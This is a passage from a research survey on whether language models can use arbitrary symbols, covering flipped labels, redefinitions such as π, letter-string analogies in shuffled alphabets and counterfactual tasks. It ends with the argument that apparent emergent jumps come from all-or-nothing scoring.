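The team also tested Codex models on inputs with no ordinary meaning. They gave each model lists of 16 numbers, labelled by which side of a hidden boundary each list fell on, and asked it to label a new list. The largest model beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

Models almost always did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones, even when answers that followed the flipped labels were scored as correct. Learning what a new label means is easier than suppressing the old meaning of a familiar one, and a model that can do the first may have little ability to do the second.

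### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Instruction tuning made models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With unrelated labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter one. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, though ordinary PaLM models did. This is probably because instruction tuning uses labels with their normal meanings, so it rewards models for relying on those meanings. The effect may depend on how a model is tuned, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family trained to follow instructions and still followed the flips.

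Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM models on arbitrary labels in a follow-up, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They took 22 language datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of characters, so the models could work out each task only from the examples in the prompt. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets with symbols not used in training. Random guessing would average 42.4% on these datasets.

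The table gives accuracy before and after symbol tuning, and for the last three tests the average gain in percentage points.

| Test | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated labels, with an instruction | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Unrelated labels, no instruction | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |
| Ordinary labels, with an instruction | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
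| Rules for changing lists of numbers | +18.2 | +11.1 | +3.6 |
| Rules for changing strings of 0s and 1s | +15.3 | +15.3 | +4.7 |
| Flipped labels | +26.5 | +33.7 | +34.0 |

The symbol tuning results are evidence against a fixed size threshold, meaning a number of parameters below which a model cannot do the task. With unrelated labels and an instruction, the smallest model initially scored exactly at the guessing rate. After 4,000 steps of symbol tuning, which took roughly an hour on 64 chips, it outscored the untuned model with nearly eight times as many parameters. Tuning added no parameters, so at least part of what the smallest model had lacked was practice at relying on the examples. The gains on lists and strings also support this, because the tuning data contained no such tasks.

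The larger models were still ahead after tuning. The 540-billion-parameter model started from higher scores and had less room to improve, so its smaller gains do not show that tuning taught it less. The smallest model lost 6.3 points on ordinary labels, and Wei, Hou and colleagues suspect that the tuning overwrote some of its prior knowledge.

Larger models gained more from symbol tuning on flipped labels. The team flipped the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a high score means the model followed the flip. Before symbol tuning, all the Flan-PaLM models scored far below chance because they kept to the labels' usual meanings. Afterwards they did about as well as PaLM models without instruction tuning, or better, so symbol tuning mostly undid the damage from instruction tuning. Their average score was still no better than guessing, though they clearly followed the flips on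 some datasets.

### Flipped labels in newer open models

In later experiments on open models, flipped labels were also harder than ordinary ones, but the results do not support a clear split between small models that ignore flipped labels and large models that follow them. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, and accuracy was still usually significantly worse when the labels were flipped.

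*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them at most eight examples. Measured against the ordinary labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% on one set of film reviews with no examples, 92.5% with eight ordinary examples, and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. One flipped example lowered its score by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. More flipped examples had a larger effect on this fairly small model, but even with eight, its answers were split about evenly between the labels' old and new meanings.

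Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override what labels mean, partly because their "override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model, however well it followed the flip. The accuracy figures support the weaker conclusion that eight examples are too few for this model.

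A model may adopt flipped labels if it is given more examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it needed to take on a persona. The study's formula, whose inputs include the number of examples, predicted the probability of a flipped answer with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. If the number of examples matters this much, the size at which models seem to start following flipped labels can differ between an experiment with 8 examples and one with 32.

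Even very small models can learn some flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with newer designs that replace some or all of the attention heads. On one group of tasks, every model, including three with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, improved as it saw more flipped examples. The transformers improved most. The models did not necessarily learn to reverse their answers reliably, but they would not have improved if they had ignored the labels.

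### Directions in a rotated world

Flipping two labels leaves a model with little to work out, because there is only one other way to assign them. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, changed the meanings of a whole system of related words. They drew small grids of 0s with a single 1 and labelled each grid with the position of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. A prompt contained 20 labelled grids and then a new one.

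A model might have seen such grids during training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the directions. In one rotated world, "north" labels the position that is really east, "east" labels south, and so on. Each label is wrong, but the relations between the words stay the same, since "south" is still opposite "north". In a third world, they assigned the words to positions at random, which destroyed those relations too.

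They tested four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. GPT-3 named the compass direction correctly on 43% of new grids in the ordinary world, 46% in the rotated worlds and 18% in the random one. Guessing at random among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time, and none of the GPT-2 models did noticeably better. The GPT-2 models' mistakes were often words unrelated to directions, while GPT-3's tended to be close to the right answer.

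In a harder version, the examples covered only some of the directions, such as north and east, and GPT-3 was tested on the others. It got 30% right in the ordinary world, 29% in the rotated worlds and 8% in the random one. The first two scores are close, which is good evidence against memorisation. The low score in the random world shows that GPT-3 needed the words' usual relations to each other, though not their usual positions, so it was not treating "north" as a wholly arbitrary sign.

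The scoring was generous because partial answers could count as correct. In a similar test with colours, for example, "red" was accepted for "deep tuscan red". Stricter scoring lowered the figures, but the trends remained. A more serious limit is that no models between 1.5 and 175 billion parameters were tested, so the results cannot show where in that range the ability appears or whether it appears suddenly.

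### Giving a familiar symbol a new meaning

In all of these tests, models learned the new meaning from examples, but a prompt can also state it. Redefine, a task by Xudong Shen, does this. It was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. An example item in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) redefines π as 462 and asks whether its first digit is 4 or 3. The correct answer is 4. The task has 1,244 items, and people agreed with the intended answers on every item in a sample.

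In every model family in the contest, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, while more than half of the largest scored 50% or less. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to large models having learned to associate π with 3.14 more firmly, which makes it harder for one line in the prompt to override that association.

Results for PaLM show that the pattern is fragile. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of the model with several kinds of prompt.

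| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition and question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| With one solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| With one solved example that spells out the reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

A single solved example raised the largest model's score by 25 points and removed the decline. The model was evidently able to use a new meaning, but often didn't when given only an instruction. This also helps reconcile Redefine with the flipped-label results, since large PaLM models followed flipped labels when the prompt had dozens of examples, but kept to a symbol's usual meaning when the prompt had only a single statement redefining it.

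The good scores of the smallest models are harder to interpret. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that on tasks like this small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one (here, using the ordinary definition). If so, the smallest model should have scored about 50%, but it scored 71.5%. It may have been copying from the prompt, where 4 appears as the first digit of 462. A model that had learned little about π and tended to copy could choose 4 without applying any definition.

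In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) redefined π, physical constants and units of measurement. They sometimes swapped two constants, so that π took the value of the golden ratio. They then asked models to calculate with the new values, which made copying less useful. If π is 500, for example, then π times 3 is 1,500. Larger models used the memorised values more often than smaller ones did, and were also more likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Changing the prompt style altered how often this happened but did not stop it.

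By late 2026 the best models had almost solved the original task. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran all 1,244 Redefine items and found that GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had not just learned to prefer the unusual answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 63.0%, slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model had scored four years earlier. A slightly older version, V4 Flash, answered 97% of Wu and Xiao's own questions correctly when it had the definitions. This suggests that V4.1 Flash's errors on Redefine have as much to do with the task's terse format as with new meanings in general.

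A language model can follow a new definition, then abandon it after one sentence of ordinary usage. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. If "letter" now means mouse, the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." should end in "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. But adding one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", switched the model's preference back to "mouse". The same sentence had little effect when there was no redefinition. The model seems to have treated the definition as one piece of evidence about how the prompt uses words, whereas a symbolic program would have applied it as a rule until told otherwise.

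### Whether in-context learning explains the results away

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024) that supposedly emergent abilities are just a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. This is plausible for benchmark tasks such as emoji movie, which depends on memory, and nonsense words grammar, which depends on linguistic knowledge. Since the BIG-bench prompts contained solved examples, jumps in performance on twenty tasks may reflect one improvement in learning from examples rather than twenty new abilities.

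Lu and colleagues' reduction of many emergent abilities to in-context learning does not settle whether the ability to use arbitrary symbols emerges with scale. A model cannot tell from memory or its knowledge of English that "foo" means negative in a particular prompt. It has to learn that from the examples, so in-context learning describes the ability here rather than offering a rival explanation for it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), treats in-context learning as itself dependent on scale. If that is right, Lu and colleagues have reduced many emergent abilities to one that may still be emergent.

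The term also covers more than one way of reaching an answer. A model might link "foo" to the general idea of an unfavourable review and apply it to each new case. Or it might copy the label of the most similar review in the prompt, which requires judging similarity but not learning a rule. A correct answer on a test with two labels could come from either method. Copying explains GPT-3's results less well on Patel and Pavlick's harder test, where no example was labelled with the correct direction and the model had to infer it from the directions it had seen.

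## Analogies and rules in unfamiliar alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because d follows c in the alphabet and l follows k. A model might give the same answer because it has learned a general concept of "the next one", or because its training text contained many alphabets and puzzles of this kind. Researchers separate these explanations by reordering the alphabet. Suppose the prompt lists all 26 letters in a new order that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r, and xyl changes to xyk. Then tnj should change to tnr, because r follows j in the new order. A solver that used the ordinary alphabet would answer tnk.

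As with flipped labels, the reasoning stays the same and only the symbols change, but the solver must also work out a rule. Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study how people make analogies in a simplified setting. These puzzles have no single correct answer. For example, someone could answer ijd to the first puzzle, using the rule "replace the last letter with d". Researchers count only the kind of answer that people generally prefer, so an answer can be marked wrong even if it follows a valid rule.

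### GPT-3 and the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its letter-string problems used six kinds of change, and could be made harder by altering the second string, for instance by doubling its letters or reversing their order. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students, with odds of a right answer 1.76 times theirs. It also tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students. Some problems used words in the second string. For example, if abc changes to abd, then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot".

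Letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, so Webb and colleagues also invented a test, the digit matrices, in which each problem is a grid of digits with one cell missing. If the rows are 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 ?, the answer is 9. GPT-3 outscored the average of 40 students on these too, although the best student got every problem right. The problems did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3, which rules out the simplest kind of recitation. But the digits kept their usual order, so the result does not show how far the skill extends. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the main digit-matrix effects with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, so the effects were not peculiar to GPT-3.

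Webb and colleagues used "emergent" to mean that GPT-3 had acquired the ability without direct training on such problems. They compared variants of a single 175-billion-parameter base model that differed in their later training, rather than a series of model sizes, so the differences in performance can be attributed to training but not to size. The newest variant, text-davinci-003, did particularly well, but earlier ones also did well on some tasks, and Webb and colleagues concluded that several factors had contributed.

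### Failures on altered alphabets

Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that GPT-3 might have seen similar letter strings in training. They tested it on the shuffled alphabet above and also changed the step from one letter to two, so that xylk changes to xylb. GPT-3 scored under 10% on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as on the ordinary problems.

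| Kind of change | Example in the ordinary alphabet | Answer needs a letter not in the string | GPT-3 with shuffled alphabet and steps of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | Yes | Under 10% |
| Move the last letter forward | abcd → abce | Yes | Under 10% |
| Move the first letter back | bcde → acde | Yes | Under 10% |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | abcwe → abcde | Yes | Under 10% |
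| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | No | Similar to the original problems |
| Put the letters in order | adcbe → abcde | No | Similar to the original problems |

Hodel and West suggest that GPT-3 did better on the last two because it only had to delete or rearrange letters it had been given. Removing a repeated letter does not depend on the alphabet. It only requires recognizing which signs are the same, as in the ABA problems, and GPT-3 could still do that after the alphabet was shuffled.

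The results are strong evidence that GPT-3 did not solve the ordinary puzzles with a procedure that works equally well for any alphabet. They are weaker evidence that it had merely memorised answers, because a model could find the right rule and then fail to look up the right letter. The hardest version also changed both the alphabet and the step size. When the alphabet was shuffled but the steps were still one letter, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every type of puzzle except those that moved the first letter back. Hodel and West took this as a sign that it could process the new alphabet, but 30% is a low threshold for that conclusion.

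They also doubted that a comparison with people could settle the matter. They pointed out that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, yet nobody would conclude that children cannot reason. On this view, how much a solver's score falls when the symbols change is more informative than the score itself.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured that fall more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. The simplest problems still used a step of one letter. Across the ordinary and altered alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse in the altered ones and worst with symbols. Harder problems were less useful for comparing alphabets,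 because people solved only 36% of those with one added complication and GPT-4 solved 27%.

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models had taken in the new alphabets by asking which letter came after a given one. GPT-4 was right every time. GPT-3 was right for 82% of the letter pairs that the shuffle had changed, and for all the symbols. So the models could find the next item in the new order when asked directly, but often failed to do so as part of an analogy.

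Unfamiliar symbols do not always make a problem harder for GPT-4. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in the digit matrices with symbols, its score barely changed, from 81% to 79%, and people's scores went from 72% to 70%. The symbol version left out problems with rising or falling digits, because symbols have no natural order, so most of its rules depended on which symbols were the same and which were different. Moving the missing cell away from the bottom right corner had a much larger effect. GPT-4's score fell to 48%, although every digit kept its meaning, while people scored 77%. GPT-4 therefore had trouble with an unfamiliar layout as well as an unfamiliar order.

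### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that language models struggle with these problems because they are bad at counting through a list, which a solver has to do to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. They gave Hodel and West's problems to GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. In one problem, qahv changed to qahm. GPT-4 wrote code that found v at position 15 and m at position 17 (counting from zero). It then inferred that the last letter moves two places and correctly changed kwbf to kwbt.

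With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. These results were statistically indistinguishable from those of nearly 200 people. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. Memorization probably doesn't explain the results with code, because GPT-4 did almost as well on a new alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up.

The averages combine very different results on different kinds of problem. GPT-4 with code solved 19 of the 20 problems that moved the last letter forward. It solved none of the 20 with a letter out of place, though 16 of its wrong answers followed some other valid rule. When it had to extend a sequence by a step of two, it failed nine times out of ten. It used code to measure the step only in its one success, and in the failures it assumed a step of one. This fits the counting explanation well.

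But with code, GPT-4 also usually reasoned through the problem in writing first, whereas the prompt without code asked for only the answer. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the code.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation because a solver can see that f follows b in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4's perfect score at naming the next letter supports them for problems with a step of one letter. Counting is a more plausible obstacle when the step is two letters, and Webb and colleagues found that those problems were also harder for people. Lewis and Mitchell add that arithmetic on letter positions goes against the purpose of letter-string problems, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed to study analogy without arithmetic.

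Still, the code result rules out the possibility that GPT-4 failed earlier because it could not find the rules at all. GPT-4 explained its correct answers accurately, and a program that adds two to a position works for any set of signs. It is unclear how much of this GPT-4 could do without a program to keep track of the positions.

### Children, adults and models

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) used shorter strings and included the comparison with children that Hodel and West had imagined but not made. The researchers gave five easy puzzles in each of three alphabets to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four of the strongest models of the time. The third alphabet was a row of keyboard symbols, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. If `* @` changes to `* %`, for example, then `~ $` should change to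 `~ {`. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored much higher than the children in the ordinary alphabet but lower than them with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but no more when the symbols were new. This is the clearest evidence in the exchange that the models' skill depended on familiar material, since a general lack of ability would have lowered their scores in every alphabet.

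Part of the difficulty was again finding the right neighbour. All four models were worse at naming the symbol two places away than the one next to it, and Llama did badly at both tasks when the alphabet was made of symbols. But Claude 3.5 named neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, and its score on the analogies still fell by 22 points, so its difficulty was in combining the steps.

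Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for immediate answers. The results of both studies may therefore be a poor guide to how models perform when they write out their reasoning first.

Results from the same period also varied between tests. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which people and language models had to express a relation between words using meaningless strings. Small models did much worse than people, GPT-4 and Llama 405B did somewhat worse, and Claude 3 matched people.

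### Arithmetic in base 9 and other counterfactual tasks

Shuffled alphabets are one example of a counterfactual task, which keeps the reasoning of a familiar task but changes an assumption behind it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues introduced the term in this sense in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), shortly before Hodel and West's response, with a set of 11 such tasks. They write the right answer as f_w(x), where x is the problem and w is the set of conditions. If x is 45 + 36 and w is ordinary base 10, the answer is 81. In base 9, columns carry at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the answer is 82. A model should do about as well in both bases if it has learned addition in general, but worse in base 9 if it has learned facts about base 10.

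Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, or a chess board on which the knights and bishops had swapped places. Wu and colleagues also included simple comprehension checks, such as asking for the next number in base 9. Hodel and West borrowed the idea of these checks, as did Lewis and Mitchell.

The models, which included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, beat chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently did much worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. The size of the drop does not measure recitation alone, because even people who understand base 9 would probably make more mistakes in it than in base 10, where they have far more practice.

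### Models that reason before answering

By 2026 the strongest models could handle a demanding version of this kind of test. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used planning problems, in which the solver gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. To deliver a package from Paris to London, for example, it might load the package onto a truck, drive the truck to London and unload the package. In a second version, the researchers replaced every name, such as "truck", "drive" and "London", with a random string. The formal rules for each action stayed the same, so conventional planning programs did equally well on both versions.

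The test had 360 new problems of eight types, and a separate program checked every plan. Unlike GPT-4 in the reply by Webb and colleagues, the models could not use tools, so they could not run code to do any of the work.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
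| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names became meaningless. Memory may have helped, because its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight types of problem from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But it never recognised the other four types, and it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four. If recognition explained most of its success, the losses should have been much heavier on the types it did not recognise.

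Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote many more tokens of reasoning on the version with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Familiar names seem to make the problem easier for the model even when it can manage without them.

The best model does nearly as well with meaningless symbols as with familiar ones on these problems, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 still lost a quarter or more of their accuracy. A shuffled alphabet poses a difficulty that random strings do not, because its letters have a familiar order that can interfere with the new one. The closest recent evidence on interference comes from Redefine, where GPT-6-astra almost always followed the new meaning of a familiar symbol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often did not. These results suggest that the strongest models of 2026 would cope with Hodel and West's alphabet, but they do not test this directly. Weaker models clearly still depend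 on what symbols usually mean.

A model may also solve a problem without having read its symbols correctly. In March 2026, Li, Kuang and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* that models which process images often misread basic symbols, such as handwritten characters and the curves on a graph, yet did comparatively well on some harder problems containing them, apparently by relying on familiar rules and patterns. Li and Webb describe the wider dispute over whether models use abstraction or surface patterns as unresolved, which is one reason they and others have turned to studying the models' internal mechanisms.

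None of these tests was designed to find out whether the ability arrived suddenly. Successive GPT models in the planning study solved 0, 20 and then 205 problems, but they differ in much more than size. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's gains largely to its training on problems that require reasoning. In the letter-string studies, GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the simplest problems, which is hard to fit to any curve of ability against scale. Detecting a jump would require the same test on a series of models that differ only in scale, and scoring that counts partial progress. A plan of 200 steps counts as a failure if a single step is invalid, so a model could improve a great deal before it solved its first problem.

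## Scoring the same answers differently: the argument that the jump comes from the metric

Many benchmarks, like the planning tests, give no credit for nearly correct answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this to explain many reported emergent abilities. It argues that larger models get each token of an answer right a little more often, and that a jump appears only when researchers turn the output into an all-or-nothing score. According to this metric argument, scores do jump, but the jump is not evidence of a sudden change in the models.

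Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right, could make gradual gains look like emergence, but they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the idea into a formula and tested its predictions.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the tokens are independent, meaning that getting one right makes the others neither more nor less likely to be right. Then

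probability of an exact match = p × p × ... × p = pᴸ

A more lenient score is token edit distance, the fewest tokens one has to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If each digit is a token, turning 5830 into 5930 takes one replacement, so the distance is 1. For answers of the right length, the average distance is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two scores for answers of five tokens.

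| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% removes one mistake from the average answer and adds 14 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 70% to 90% also removes one mistake, but adds 42 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the cross-entropy loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, the exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is roughly e^(−L × loss). Suppose the loss starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Six models, each ten times larger than the last, would then score 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37%, 61% and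 78% on five-token answers. On a graph, the first two would seem unable to do the task.

But this curve rises gradually, taking a thousandfold increase in parameters to go from 2% to 61%. Longer answers shift it to the right on a logarithmic scale without making it steeper. With ten tokens instead of five, each model scores what a model a tenth of its size scored before. Doubling a model's size would raise a score of 2% only to about 4%. A jump between two models of similar size therefore requires the loss on the task to fall much faster than in this example. Otherwise, the models have to be far apart in size, and Schaeffer and colleagues list having too few large models as one cause of apparent jumps.

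They also acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. Arithmetic mistakes often occur together, because forgetting to carry can spoil several digits. A model that gets each of five tokens right 90% of the time would get 59% of its answers entirely correct if mistakes were independent. The true figure could be as high as 90%, if all the mistakes fall in the same answers, or as low as 50%, if no answer contains more than one. In the first case the exact-match score equals the per-token accuracy, so the two rise at the same rate.

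Multiplying probabilities also doesn't matter when the answer is a single token, as in the ABA problems that Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B. A scoring rule can still create a jump on such tasks if it counts only the model's top choice, as in the earlier example where "blick" overtakes "fep".

### Small tests

Part of a flat stretch near zero may come from having too few questions. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries on average, it has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, where the smallest score above zero is 1%, ten times its true success rate. The chance of scoring zero falls to 37% with 1,000 questions and 5% with 3,000.

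Exact match makes this worse because it produces very low success rates. A model that gets each of five tokens right a quarter of the time will get the whole answer right about once in 1,000 tries. On a short test, it would look the same as a model that never gets anything right.

### Re-scored arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their predictions on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

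When they generated more test questions, all four models scored above chance even with exact match, including those that had seemed to fail completely. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts. The formula therefore describes these two tasks fairly well, even though the independence assumption is not strictly true.

The main weakness is the gap in tested model sizes between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where GPT-3's jumps on three- to five-digit sums had appeared. A curve through four points can look smooth even if performance changed abruptly in that gap. The two tasks also use only ordinary arithmetic signs, so the results show how the models learned to calculate but give little evidence about unfamiliar symbols.

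### Which metrics show jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Using the breakthroughness formula, they looked for jumps under each of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-bench's tasks and found them under at most five. They also examined emergent abilities that Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand. More than 92% of these appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

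The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The share of tasks that showed a jump under each metric would be more informative. Scoring the same task in two ways is a fairer comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues were able to do this for LaMDA because its outputs were available.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the Brier score to re-score multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 45% to 55%, the Brier score improves only from 0.30 to 0.20, while accuracy on the question goes from 0 to 1.

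Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. One group of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their errors shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a fixed cut-off, the score jumped. A second group classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but the score jumped when the researchers required several correct classifications in a row. They also produced a jump in a third group, which recognised handwritten digits.

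These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump without any sudden change in the networks. A sudden improvement in a model could produce a similar curve, so the experiments don't establish that the scoring rule caused the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

### Loss and partial credit

An appendix to Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper contains some of the best evidence on both sides. They measured cross-entropy loss on six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergent abilities. Three tasks required the model to write an answer (modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and converting words into the International Phonetic Alphabet), and the other three were multiple choice.

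Loss was already improving on all six tasks among models with up to about 27 billion parameters. This supports the metric argument, since these models were getting closer to the right answers in a way that the usual scores missed. But on the three writing tasks, Wei and colleagues also saw an "elbow" in the loss where the scores jumped, meaning that the loss had been falling gradually and then began to fall faster.

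The elbow matters because the metric argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* still says that the measures underlying the jumps, including cross-entropy loss, follow a smooth and predictable power law. That fits loss on ordinary text well, but apparently not loss on these three tasks. A faster fall in the loss would also help explain jumps that are too steep for the formula above. However, people spotted the elbow by eye in a graph with one training run at each size, so it is weaker evidence than a measured break that recurs across runs.

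Wei and colleagues also tested whether scores still jumped when answers could earn partial credit. On three writing tasks, they applied every metric that BIG-bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by the words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. Scores still jumped on all three tasks, so they concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain the jumps. They left out word unscrambling because they considered exact match the only sensible metric for it.

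A score that gives partial credit can still distort progress. BLEU multiplies the match rates for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. The jumps that Wei and colleagues found under these metrics could therefore have the same cause as jumps under exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues did not settle this, because they re-scored answers on other tasks.

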